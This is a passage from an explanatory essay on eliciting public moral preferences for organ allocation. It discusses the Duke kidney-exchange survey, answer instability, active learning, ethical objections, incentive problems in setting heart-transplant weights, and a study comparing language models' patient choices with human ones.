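Two further groups in the second study also had to say immediately whether they agreed with the AI. Those told they favoured life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56 per cent of the time, and those told they favoured dependents chose that patient 49 per cent of the time, a difference in the wrong direction.

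The evidence that the fake AI changed people's choices is weak. None of its effects was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, even though the tests looked for a change in only one direction. The groups that got no verdict differed by five points between the two studies, as much as the AI's effect in the third. Chan and colleagues also left out people who couldn't remember their verdict, who were probably the least affected by it. The psychologists' verdict on life expectancy had a clear effect, so people's priorities can change when the source seems authoritative.

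Newer work suggests that an AI that gives reasons has more influence. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's classic experiments, in which people go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer. Its 165 participants faced moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did. The dilemmas weren't about kidneys, but the result is a reason not to show people AI advice while surveying their values.

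### Twenty people explain themselves

Surveys record what people choose but not how they decide. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, researchers interviewed 20 Americans between January and July 2024. They asked each person to imagine being on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. The interviewees said which facts about a patient should count, then talked through three pairs of patients. The researchers took two of the pairs from the stability study because many participants in that study had changed their answers to them.

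The interviewees disagreed about which features mattered, and those who agreed on a feature often used it differently. Some counted each dependent, while others considered only whether a patient had any. Several treated waiting time as important only once it reached five to ten years, after the interviewer mentioned that people live that long on dialysis on average. Half of the 20 interviewees used a threshold or similar adjustment.

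They also gave different reasons for the same preference. Some wanted past drinking to count because it might predict whether a patient would look after the new kidney. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings should bear the consequences. In the Duke survey, both groups would have chosen the lighter drinker and raised the same score, but they would probably disagree about a patient who had since completed treatment for alcoholism.

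In hard cases, many interviewees first ignored small differences and then based their decision on a single feature. Two people could do this and reach opposite results. In the third pair, the hard case described earlier, one chose patient B for the extra years of life and another chose patient A for the longer wait. Others added up points for each patient, which is much closer to a scoring model.

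Six of the 20 people lacked confidence in their judgments, some because they wanted more information. Four changed their minds as they talked. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter but then began using them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the operation.

Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in this field, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. Some hoped a computer would be impartial, and one said that leaving the calculations to a machine would spare them guilt. Others feared errors, bias against marginalised groups or a loss of empathy. Most wanted a person to make the final decision. Participants knew from the start that the researchers were interested in whether AI could help, which may have made some of them more favourable to it.

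Interviews with twenty people about three pairs each can show that these ways of deciding exist, but not how common they are. People's explanations may also differ from what produced their choices. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many people said adding up weighted features was closest to their own, although none could give exact weights. So the scoring model matches the way many of them like to think they decide, even if their reasoning about particular patients was less orderly.

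### A rule that no score can follow

One interviewee compared years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. This is different from giving years a large weight, as a similar rule about age shows.

Suppose someone gives the kidney to the younger patient if the ages differ by ten years or more, and otherwise to the lighter drinker. Three patients need a kidney:

| Patient | Age | Drinks per day |
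|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 |
| B | 38 | 3 |
| C | 46 | 1 |

A and B are only eight years apart, so the choice depends on drinking and B wins. B and C are also eight years apart, so C wins. But A and C are sixteen years apart, so the choice depends on age and A wins.

We can try to reproduce these choices with fixed weights by subtracting *a* points from a patient's score for each year of age and *d* points for each daily drink.

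- **B beats A:** two fewer drinks must outweigh eight more years, so 2d > 8a, or d > 4a.
- **C beats B:** the differences are the same, so again d > 4a.
- **A beats C:** sixteen fewer years must outweigh four more drinks, so 16a > 4d, or d < 4a.

No values of a and d satisfy all three. Giving each patient a separate score, as the Duke team's direct method does, won't help either, because B would need a higher score than A, C a higher score than B, and A a higher score than C.

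The rule didn't cause this problem in the Duke survey because every patient was either 30 or 70, so ages differed by forty years or not at all. With only two values per feature, "age first, then drinking, then health" can easily be written as a sum, with 4 points for youth, 2 for light drinking and 1 for good health. Answers about the eight profiles therefore couldn't show whether people use rules like this. A working system with realistic ages would encounter such rules.

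However, a fixed score has an advantage over the rule because it ranks patients in a consistent order. If A, B and C all want the same kidney, the rule can't determine who should get it, because each patient loses to one of the others. Someone who saw all three patients together might well revise the rule. An exchange that compares many patients at once needs a consistent order, so it may have to depart from the way people judge pairs. It should then justify the order on other grounds, since the people surveyed didn't choose it.

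### Choosing the next question

A survey with more features than Duke's would have too many possible pairs for anyone to judge them all, so researchers have turned to active learning, in which a computer chooses each question based on the answers so far. The computer fits a rough model of the person, finds a pair that would reveal the most about that person's weights, asks about it and updates the model.

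*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on simulated people whose true preferences the researchers knew. They compared random questions with two versions of active learning. The first picks the pair for which the current model's prediction is closest to 50–50. The second, a Bayesian version, tracks many models that could explain the answers so far and picks the question that should best distinguish them. The simulated people answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers tested the fitted models on 1,000 new pairs.

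Active learning did better than random questions when simulated people's preferences stayed the same and fitted the model. To make the simulated people more realistic, the researchers then had some of them change their preferences partway through, for example by ignoring every feature but one. With five features, the Bayesian version of active learning usually overtook random questions within 10 to 20 further answers. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both versions of active learning often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they chose later questions using answers that no longer applied.

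Active learning also helped little, and sometimes did worse than random questions, when the simulated people followed if-then rules that the computer's weighted-sum model couldn't represent. It helped less, too, when they relied on facts the computer didn't have.

The result most relevant to the stability study concerns two kinds of inconsistency. In one, a person has fixed weights w but makes a random error ε when comparing two patients, and so picks the first patient if

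w·x₁ − w·x₂ + ε > 0

where x₁ and x₂ are the two patients' features. Errors of this kind mostly affect close calls. The Bayesian version coped well with them and still beat random questions. In the other kind, the weights themselves vary, and the person in effect draws a new w for every question. Here active learning lost nearly all of its advantage unless the variation was small.

Close calls are also the most informative questions, because they show where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that these are the questions on which people change their answers. An easy choice, such as the one between YRH and OFC, would get a reliable answer but give the computer almost no new information.

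### Building the rules into the model

Another response is to change the model. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) developed two-stage models. The first stage applies learned rules to the features, and the second combines the results with a fixed rule such as Bradley-Terry. The first stage could, for instance, learn that someone cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many. On a kidney allocation task, the new models matched or exceeded the accuracy of earlier ones.

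This keeps the model readable, unlike a neural network, and captures many of the thresholds that came up in the interviews. If the first stage adjusts each patient's features separately, every patient still gets a single score, so the model can't follow the age rule above or reproduce the circle of A, B and C. If the first stage instead works on the difference between two patients, it could learn to ignore age gaps under ten years.

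Matching the accuracy of earlier models doesn't show that the new ones capture how people reason, because very different procedures can predict the same choices. Instability also limits how accurate any model can be. If people go against their usual choice 14 per cent of the time on hard pairs, a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would still be wrong on 14 per cent of those answers. It would be better to test whether the model predicts unusual cases, such as circular preferences, or whether people recognise its rules as their own.

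### Noise, or a view still forming?

When someone answers the same question differently the second time, the change may be noise around a settled view, or they may still be working out what they think. The noise can come from indifference, since someone who sees two patients as equal can pick either on different days without changing their mind.

The stability study could have helped distinguish these interpretations. If people are forming a view, their answers should change more in the first few sessions than in the last few. If the changes are noise, answers should differ as often between the two showings in a day as between showings a week apart. Boerstler and colleagues collected the data for both comparisons, but their published figures combine all the showings.

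People's answers on easy pairs were almost perfectly stable, which suggests that they have firm views about what counts in a patient's favour. In Chan and colleagues' second study, participants who were asked whether they agreed with the AI's verdict answered before judging any patients. Among those told that they cared more about dependents, the ones who disagreed went on to choose the longer-lived patient 81 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who agreed. This suggests that many people knew their priorities in advance, though they may just have been staying consistent with what they had said a minute earlier.

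Chan and colleagues noticed in pilot tests that people took about three pairs to get used to the task. Keswani and colleagues report that many people's weights in the stability study changed considerably between sessions. The four interviewees who changed their minds gave reasons as they did so, which doesn't look like random error. People probably know roughly what matters, but are still deciding how much weight to give each consideration when they conflict.

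If the changes are mostly noise, the Duke scores are fairly reliable. If respondents to the 2017 survey were as changeable on hard pairs as those in the stability study, about 58 of the 289 who chose between YFC and ORH would switch when asked again. Because they would switch in both directions, the typical net movement would be only about eight votes. The original split was 151 to 138, so a net movement of seven towards ORH would reverse the result, and the chance of that is about one in five. The 62 per cent majority for YFH over ORH would be safe, because reversing it would take a net movement of 35.

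The ranking is even safer, because it depends on wins across all the pairs. Noise would mainly bring the scores closer together. If 70 per cent of people really favour one patient, but everyone has a 14 per cent chance of choosing the other patient by mistake, about 64 per cent of the survey answers will favour the first. That makes the ratio between the two scores too small but doesn't change their order, and the order was nearly all that mattered in the simulations.

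A larger survey won't fix the problem if people are still forming their views. Random errors cancel out, but people who think harder about a question may hear the same arguments and move in the same direction. Five of the 20 interviewees, for example, worried about discrimination by age. A Duke respondent who ranks patients by age, then drinking, then health would give YFH five wins and ORH three. If that person decided on reflection that age shouldn't count, and split the resulting ties evenly, ORH would get 6.5 wins and YFH 2.5. Each such change of mind cuts YFH's lead over ORH by six wins. That lead was 143 wins in the survey, so ORH could move ahead if 24 people, or 8 per cent of the sample, changed their minds in this way.

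The researchers could find out whether this happens by inviting respondents back after a discussion, showing them the same 28 pairs and letting them flip a coin. Meanwhile, they could check the original answers for consistency. Each respondent judged every pair, so the researchers can count how often a person chose in circles, preferring one profile to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Someone clicking at random would do this in about 14 of the 56 possible groups of three profiles. A respondent with almost no circles had a consistent view that day, but might still change it after a discussion.

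## Should surveyed judgments decide who gets an organ?

An exchange would still need a reason to act on the Duke survey's results even if every respondent had thought about the eight patients for a week, discussed them with other people, and ended up with the same answers. Most people would give a kidney to a light drinker before a heavy drinker, but that does not mean an algorithm should.

### From what people judge to what software should do

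The Duke team asked people whether kidney exchanges should consider more than medical and practical facts, and people said yes. Jana Schaich Borg, the team's neuroscientist, said in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which helped fund the work, that the team treated this as an empirical question. They were finding out what people want, not arguing that people are right to want it. She granted that someone could make a convincing case for considering only medical and practical facts, but said that most people don't agree with it.

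*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (2023) objects that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Studies consistently find that the public wants "own fault" to count against patients who drink, smoke or decline vaccinations, but the article argues that even a complete consensus would not settle what policymakers should do.

Basing the policy on the survey requires a further premise. One possibility is that agreement is evidence of the right answer, which Freedman and colleagues used to justify pooling the responses. But this premise fails if most people share a false belief, for instance about how much control heavy drinkers have over their drinking.

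Another possible reason to use surveyed judgments is that people are entitled to decide how a shared institution runs, even if they sometimes decide badly. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the team's philosopher, came close to this view in the Templeton interview. He imagined North Carolina giving lower priority to convicted murderers while California refused to. He would let both states try their policies for some years and learn from each other, without telling either that it was wrong. Californians might notice that law-abiding people were dying, and North Carolinians that their rule worked against African Americans.

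But he also said he would be upset if a state refused to give kidneys to African Americans at all, and called the idea horrendous. A survey can't guarantee that limit, because a majority might support the refusal.

Sinnott-Armstrong's safeguard is to correct people's judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias before using them. He defines bias as the influence of something the person thinks should not count. This correction works well for prejudices that people would disown, but it would not change the view of someone who openly believes that race should matter, because that person is not biased in this sense. He does not think that majorities make things right. In the same interview he said that beliefs about women's rights have changed over the past century but the rights themselves have not. His position therefore needs moral standards from outside the survey, but the Duke method has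 only the filter on features, which also came from a survey.

### Values that are already in the weights

People who favour public input point out that somebody has to choose the weights. In The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, the Duke researchers said that panels of experts already make choices that are just as grim. Schaich Borg said an algorithm could bring people's biases into the open for discussion. John Dickerson said he didn't think anyone on the team wanted to fully crowdsource organ allocation. The team had described "a more principled method" of combining preferences.

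The US kidney exchange gives extra points to children and to people who once donated an organ, and at least the second of these is a moral reward. Schaich Borg therefore exaggerated when she told the Templeton interviewer that exchanges go purely by medical and practical considerations. "Medical need" isn't neutral either. *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation* (2017), a British interview study, found that kidney patients considered medical criteria the best basis for allocation. It noted that people tend to assume medical need is objective, although assessing it may require moral judgement.

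Freedman and colleagues doubt that doctors have special authority over such questions. They write in a footnote that medical training does not seem especially helpful for deciding how important it is that a patient has small children. That seems right. Surgeons can estimate how long a kidney will last, but their training does not equip them to decide how many years of kidney function a child's need for a parent is worth.

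The claim that a survey makes values visible is weaker, since the American committee already publishes its points and reasons. But a survey also records disagreement, which a committee's table does not. A 70-year-old light drinker who loses a tie-break to a young heavy drinker could point out that a large minority of respondents would have chosen her. Still, telling her that most of 289 online workers preferred the other patient would be a poor explanation.

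### Who knows enough, and who lives with the result?

The Duke respondents read that a patient had "skin cancer in remission" but were not told what that meant for survival. Some may have imagined a minor operation years ago and others a disease about to return. Freedman and colleagues concede that whoever makes the real decisions should be able to get expert advice, for example about this prognosis. The British study concluded that even patients, who know some of the issues in allocation, can't make well-informed judgements about policies without complete information.

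Online workers also have no personal stake in who gets a kidney. Researchers can instead ask patients, who do. For *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, Tong, Jan and colleagues (2012) held six group sessions in Australia with a total of 37 people who were on dialysis or living with a transplanted kidney. The participants named and ranked the criteria that mattered to them, and the researchers analysed the reasons they gave.

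Having a stake in the decision makes people careful, but it can also bias them. A dialysis patient with two children may sincerely believe that patients with dependents should get priority, and would also move up the list if they did.

The wider public has a practical claim to be heard because transplant systems depend on its willingness to donate. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, report that a recent loss of confidence in the American system led to a significant drop in registered donors. Maintaining donor numbers might therefore seem to be a reason for allocation to follow public opinion.

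*Liver Transplantation for Alcoholics with Terminal Liver Disease* (1996) reports an old reply to that argument, which is that discriminating against alcoholics to keep up support for transplants would base policy on distorted perceptions. Many people picture an alcoholic as a drunk driver, but the two groups only partly overlap. The need for trust is a good reason to consult people and explain the rules, but a much weaker reason to adopt a rule that would otherwise be unfair.

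### Blame for drinking

Ethicists have long written about whether past drinking should affect a patient's priority for a transplant, mostly in the case of livers. In 1991 Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler argued that it may be fair to give people with alcohol-related liver failure lower priority than people whose livers failed for other reasons. Many such proposals rest on luck egalitarianism, the view that society should make up for bad luck before it makes up for the results of people's choices. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (2025), patients are responsible in this sense only if they knew that alcohol could damage the liver and were able to control their drinking.

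Both conditions are hard to establish. Addiction weakens control, and genes and circumstances affect who becomes addicted. Even if a patient did choose to drink, something else may have caused the illness. *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker in allocation of deceased donor organs for patients suffering from alcohol-related end-stage liver disease?* (2023) adds poverty, class and early role models to these influences. It also reports the concern that such rules would stigmatise patients and harm their relationship with their doctors. A patient who expects to lose priority for drinking has a reason to lie about it, and a doctor who doesn't know about the drinking can't treat it.

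Another objection is that it is inconsistent to single out drinking. According to the 1996 review, critics of Moss and Siegler's position asked why alcoholism should count when smoking and chronic obesity do not. The same objection can be raised against the Duke survey. Its "behavioural health" category included diet and drug use, but drinking was the only behaviour mentioned in the patient profiles.

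The argument differs somewhat for kidneys. *Responsibility and Priority in Liver Transplantation* (2009) points out that patients with kidney failure can survive for some time on dialysis, while patients with liver failure die without a transplant. A lower place in the queue is therefore less likely to be fatal for a kidney patient. But long waits on dialysis also kill people, so the difference is one of degree.

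Members of the Duke team later studied what people mean when they hold drinking against a patient. *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?* (Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 188 people on Mechanical Turk read eight scenarios in which two patients needed the same kidney. The patients were alike except that one had abused drugs, drunk heavily, smoked or eaten badly, and that patient never got the kidney. Each behaviour appeared in two scenarios, one where the patient stopped after the diagnosis and one where the patient continued. Participants then rated how responsible that patient was for the behaviour, for the organ failure and for not getting the kidney.

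Whether a man is responsible for his drinking, for his kidney disease, and for being denied a kidney are three separate questions. He may be responsible for drinking but not for the disease, if he had no way of knowing that drinking could lead to it. He may also be responsible for the disease while the doctor or the health system is responsible for denying him the kidney.

Participants were more favourable to patients who had stopped their risky behaviour. Across the experiments, they saw patients who didn't know the risks as less at fault. But whether a patient could have found out about the risks better predicted who participants thought should get the kidney. A patient who never looked at an easily available warning would get less sympathy than one who had no warning available.

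The Duke profiles included neither fact. They gave the number of drinks "prior to diagnosis" and left respondents to guess whether the patient had stopped, was addicted or had known about the danger. The heavy penalty for drinking in the Duke scores therefore averages over their different guesses. A real exchange that applied it would penalise patients whom the same respondents might have excused if they had known more.

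Some people count drinking against a patient because they think it indicates how much good a transplant would do. In *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* (2020), members of the public were ambivalent about "own fault", and some wanted to use it only for this purpose. If that is the reason, an exchange should use a medical estimate of the benefit instead of the patient's drinking.

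Chan and colleagues consider only whom to prefer when two people need the same kidney, and do not argue for refusing anyone. If a kidney is available and nobody else needs it, they say, almost everyone would agree that a patient with a history of unhealthy behaviour should have it. The Duke scores were also used only to choose between patients. Even so, in the simulations they substantially cut low-ranked patients' chances of getting a kidney when those patients were in hard-to-match pairs.

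### Does age count against equal worth?

Giving priority to the young seems to conflict with the idea that every life is equally valuable. Sinnott-Armstrong answered this in the Templeton interview by counting years instead of lives. He argued that a year of an 85-year-old's life is worth as much as a year of a 25-year-old's, but the 25-year-old has more years left. The older person has also already lived through the years that the younger one is looking forward to.

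His answer contains two arguments that can give different results. The benefit argument is that the kidney should go to whoever would gain the most years of life. The fair-shares argument is that people who have had fewer years should come first. If a kidney would give a 30-year-old 20 more years and a 70-year-old ten, both arguments favour the 30-year-old. But if the 30-year-old has another illness and would gain only eight years, the benefit argument favours the 70-year-old, while the fair-shares argument still favours the 30-year-old.

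The Duke survey can't separate these two reasons, because it gave no information about how long patients would live. An exchange would need to know which reason people had. If they cared about benefit, it could replace age with an estimate of years gained, and a fit 70-year-old would no longer lose priority because of her age, but if they cared about fair shares, she would lose priority however fit she was.

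Neither argument fully resolves the objection that each patient has an equal claim. On that view, a 70-year-old and a 30-year-old both stand to lose the rest of their lives, and adding up years treats the years as what matters rather than the patients. People who hold this view would break ties by lottery or waiting time. Sinnott-Armstrong accepted that objections would remain and thought that different communities might decide differently.

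### What the team's replies leave open

The Duke researchers never claimed their scores were fit for use, and Sinnott-Armstrong called the project "nowhere near ready for real practice". Freedman and colleagues wrote that a real scheme would need finer categories, expert advice, and input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. They declined to say whether the effect on hard-to-match pairs was a reason for or against using such scores.

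These replies refute the complaint that the team wanted Mechanical Turk workers to ration kidneys, but they leave open how the consultation would work. If surgeons think past drinking is irrelevant and patients think it is crucial, somebody must decide whose view prevails, or how much weight each group gets. The replies also leave open whether any criterion would be off limits if all the groups supported it. Freedman and colleagues left the structure of the process to future research and concluded that there were "no fundamental technical obstacles" to building the system, but the moral and political obstacles are harder.

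Sinnott-Armstrong's other reply was that humans would still decide. He described a hospital committee with ten cases to settle in an hour. The computer predicts what the committee would decide if it followed its stated values without error. If the predictions differ from the committee's judgments in only two cases, the members can spend the hour on those. They might find that the computer was wrong and correct it, or find that they had overlooked something.

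This is an attractive use of a moral model, and it avoids most of the objections above, because the committee consults its own values and makes the final decision. The kidney exchange algorithm, by contrast, applies one set of scores, taken from strangers, to every tie, and no committee reviews the ties. Schaich Borg noted that surgeons can always reject the computer's recommendation. That lets a surgeon turn down an offered kidney, but the surgeon of the patient who lost the tie never receives an offer.

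Local variation also fits exchanges badly. If hospitals in North Carolina and California belong to the same pool, they can't each try their own rule on murderers. As Schaich Borg observed, the United States has several exchanges, so one could adopt moral weights while another did not. Patients might then choose between them, and those with low scores would have good reason to leave the exchange that used the weights.

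### How American policy already asks people

For some organs, weights from a public comparison exercise are now used outside research. American policymakers have been replacing broad priority tiers with a system called continuous distribution, which gives each patient a single score, a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency, expected benefit and distance from the donor. The United States already allocates lungs this way, and policymakers are developing a version for hearts.

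The national transplant network used the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977, to help set the weights. Participants see two attributes at a time, such as blood type and distance, and say which is more important if all else is equal. In the method's usual form, people also say how many times more important it is. Anagnostides and colleagues quote the network's statement that "anyone can participate".

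Suppose a participant rates urgency as twice as important as expected survival and four times as important as a short distance, and survival as twice as important as distance. The weights are then in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57, 29 and 14 per cent. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method finds the weights that fit them best.

The network's exercise resembles the Duke study in using pairwise comparisons to produce weights. The main difference is that Duke respondents compared patients, while the network's participants compare attributes. Comparing attributes is more direct but also more abstract. A person may say that urgency matters more than survival and then balk at giving a heart to someone who will die within a month even with the transplant. The network's participants also differ from Duke's in that they include transplant surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators,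 which is close to the mix Freedman and colleagues recommended.

Anagnostides and colleagues raise two problems with the questions. First, there are too many attributes for anyone to compare every pair. Second, "all else being equal" often makes no medical sense because the attributes are correlated. For example, a very urgent patient may also be less likely to survive the operation.

### When the people asked have a stake

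Inviting the people affected also brings in people who can gain from the answers. A small rural hospital benefits if organs travel farther, because it can then receive them from donors elsewhere, while a city hospital benefits if they stay close. Anagnostides and colleagues expect staff at each kind of hospital to lean towards their own interests when they answer. Patients can exaggerate the importance of whatever would raise their own priority. Hospitals can also influence which attributes the score includes, for example by arguing for one-year or five-year survival, whichever makes their record look better.

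A small calculation shows how this could change who gets a heart. Take the weights above and two patients, rated from 0 to 1 on each attribute:

| | Urgency | Survival | Closeness | Score with honest weights | Score after exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient P | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.575 |
| Patient Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.600 |

Suppose 100 people take part and all honestly hold the weights 57, 29 and 14. Thirty of them work at city hospitals but claim that closeness deserves 50 per cent, splitting the rest between urgency and survival in the old ratio. If the organisers average everyone's weights, closeness rises from 14 to 25 per cent and Q overtakes P. These numbers are invented, and the network may combine answers differently. But a complete fix is unlikely, because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, with three or more options, any voting rule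 that lets every option win and isn't a dictatorship will sometimes reward a voter for lying.

Anagnostides and colleagues infer from incentives that people misreport their values, but do not measure how often this happens. Their one example, a tentative survey about hearts, is weak. It gave a weight of 13.9 per cent to having once been a living donor, although past donation does not indicate medical urgency. They acknowledge that rewarding donors may encourage donation. Few people waiting for a heart can have donated a kidney or part of a liver, so gratitude explains the result better than self-interest does. The kidney exchange committee also rewards past donors.

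They have better evidence that hospitals respond strategically to allocation rules in general. In 2018 a new policy moved heart patients with a certain balloon pump into the second of six priority tiers. The share of transplant recipients who had been on the pump beforehand rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent. Some of this increase may be medically justified, and a doctor might defend the rest as correcting a crude rule for an urgent patient. Using national records from 2010 to 2024, they also found a small jump in heart transplants each May, just after one of the periods for judging hospitals' results ends. This is consistent with hospitals delaying risky operations until the new period, although the researchers say that establishing this would take a more careful causal analysis.

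They recommend random audits of pump use, with penalties when a hospital can't justify it. An inspector can check a patient's blood pressure, but audits won't work for values because no record shows whether a surgeon honestly believes that distance deserves 50 per cent. For values, they recommend designing the questions and the method of combining answers so that people gain less by exaggerating.

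The participants in the Duke study were paid strangers with little reason to misstate their views on who should get a kidney, which gives them an advantage over the experts and patients whom the study's critics would prefer. One way to use both groups would be to have doctors supply the facts, have a cross-section of the public with no immediate stake set the weights, and let patients and donors challenge the result before it takes effect. This would not remove self-interest from the process, but it would keep it from influencing the weights.

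### Asking about results instead of patients

The position paper also argues that choosing between two patients, or weighting their attributes, is a judgment about means. People ultimately care about how the whole system performs, and nobody can work that out from a pair of patients. This criticism applies directly to the Duke study. The Duke team never asked respondents whether they would accept an exchange that matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured, a disparity that emerged only in the simulations.

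In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked participants to compare two complete sets of results for the national heart transplant system. In one question, option B would lead to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A and more years of life gained per heart, but also 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from poor communities. Participants chose an option or said it was too close to call.

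The method assumes that a person values a set of results x by a weighted sum, Σ w(k)·x(k), where x(k) is the result on objective k, scaled so that higher is better. If someone prefers x to y, then

Σ w(k)·(x(k) − y(k)) > 0

and the software can discard all the weights that break this inequality. Take two objectives, life years and fairness, with weights t and 1 − t. Someone who prefers results of (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) must have t above 0.5. If the same person then prefers (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), t must be below two-thirds. Two answers have narrowed t from anywhere between 0 and 1 to a sixth of that range.

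With six objectives, the software asks up to 30 questions of this kind, each designed to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. If that doesn't determine the weights, it asks the person to rank a small sample of results, one comparison at a time. It then eliminates every candidate that the ranking rules out, and repeats. The second stage is slower but is mathematically guaranteed to finish, provided that the weighted sum is right and the answers are accurate.

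Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, answering about 40 questions each. The results exclude people who gave up, which they did after eight questions on average. The researchers then asked ten more questions to test each person's weights. The weights predicted 76 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding questions that people found too close to call.

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts so as to score as highly as possible on them. They tested it on records of the patients and donor hearts that arrived between April and December 2019, and compared it with the current American policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years:

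| Result | Average weight | Current policy | Most years gained | Policy from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
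| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles each heart travels | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score relative to perfect foresight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The last row compares each policy with the best possible result if all patient and heart arrivals had been known in advance. The surveyed policy raises the score from 0.66 to 0.95, but the rule that only counts years of life reaches 0.92 without a survey, so it accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement. The survey had more effect on who benefited. Compared with the years-only rule, the surveyed policy raised the transplant rate by more than five percentage points for poor communities and more than three for hard-to-match patients, with almost no loss in years of life.

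The gain in years is also a prediction. If the model overestimates the gain for some patients, a policy that selects for high predictions will favour those patients and look better than it is. The 26 academics surveyed also can't represent the country. Zilberstein and colleagues compare the number of respondents with the number of large American heart transplant centres, but that doesn't show that the respondents resemble the people who run or depend on those centres.

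Asking about results improves on the Duke method by letting respondents see how a priority would affect everyone before they endorse it, without having to judge a particular drinker. But people with a stake could still exaggerate, and the elicitation method accounts only for careless answers, not dishonest ones. City hospital staff, for example, could overstate how much they care about miles travelled, and averaging the weights would pass some of that exaggeration on to the policy.

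It also leaves out moral views that aren't about results. Some people think a patient's past drinking should not count even if counting it would save more years of life, and others think it should count even if that would save none. Neither group could express its view by choosing between totals. Age also still affects who gets priority, because the largest weight went to years of life gained and younger patients will often have more years to gain. A policy built on that weight can put a 70-year-old behind a 30-year-old even if nobody said it should.

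## Do language models choose as the surveyed people did?

Surveys and interviews take time and money, and a hospital could instead ask a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that has learned from huge amounts of text. *Who Gets the Kidney?*, released in June 2025 and revised in 2026, tests whether such models choose the same patients as people do. Dickerson, who had worked on the Duke study, wrote it with Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce of Penn State University.

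They tested nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All of them date from 2024 or 2025. The questions came from three earlier surveys:

- **The 28 Duke pairs.** Each model went through all 28 pairs 30 times, and the researchers compared its choices with those of the 289 Duke respondents.
- **Fourteen pairs from the coin-flip study.** These patients differ in age, drinking and number of dependents. Each model answered the set 60 times.
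- **Pairs from the two-week stability study.** Each model answered each pair 30 times.

For the first two sets, each run was a single conversation, so the model's context included its earlier answers, much as a person would remember theirs.

### Ranking the eight profiles

All nine models put the same two profiles at the top as people did (YRH and YRC) and the same two at the bottom (OFH and OFC). This is not a demanding test, because anyone who cares least about general health will produce that result, whether they put age or drinking first. The models differed on the four profiles in between. The table gives the percentage of its comparisons that each profile won:

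| Profile | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Strict "age first" rule | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YRH | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| YRC | 77 | 83 | 85 | 86 | 74 | 85 |
| YFH | 63 | 60 | 68 | 71 | 57 | 43 |
| ORH | 56 | 58 | 47 | 43 | 72 | 68 |
| YFC | 43 | 42 | 54 | 57 | 29 | 34 |
| ORC | 36 | 41 | 31 | 29 | 43 | 51 |
| OFH | 24 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 22 | 11 |
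| OFC | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The "age first" column, which is not from the study, gives the results for someone who always picks the younger patient, then the lighter drinker, then the healthier one.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro ranked the profiles exactly as people did. Five models ranked the old light drinker (ORH) above the young heavy drinker (YFH), although Gemma's margin was only 61 to 59, too small to mean much.

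Four models almost always chose by a single feature when the patients differed on it. When the patients' ages differed, the two DeepSeek models chose the younger one 96 or 97 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for people. When their drinking differed, Llama 3.3 chose the lighter drinker about 96 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 93 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for people. Dickerson and colleagues write that the DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient whatever the other features and that the other two always favoured the lighter drinker, which slightly overstates their own figures.

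How far a model's ranking departs from people's also depends on the ranking method. The paper's appendix re-ranks the profiles with the Kemeny-Young rule, which finds the order that agrees with as many head-to-head choices as possible. Under this rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer matches the people's order in the table, because all four young profiles come first in its ranking. But the people's order changes too. In the Duke survey, YFC narrowly beat ORH, and the other head-to-head majorities also fit an "age first" order. So the DeepSeek order, which the paper presents as a departure from human priorities, is the order that human majorities produce. The DeepSeek models differed from people mainly in how rarely they made exceptions to it.

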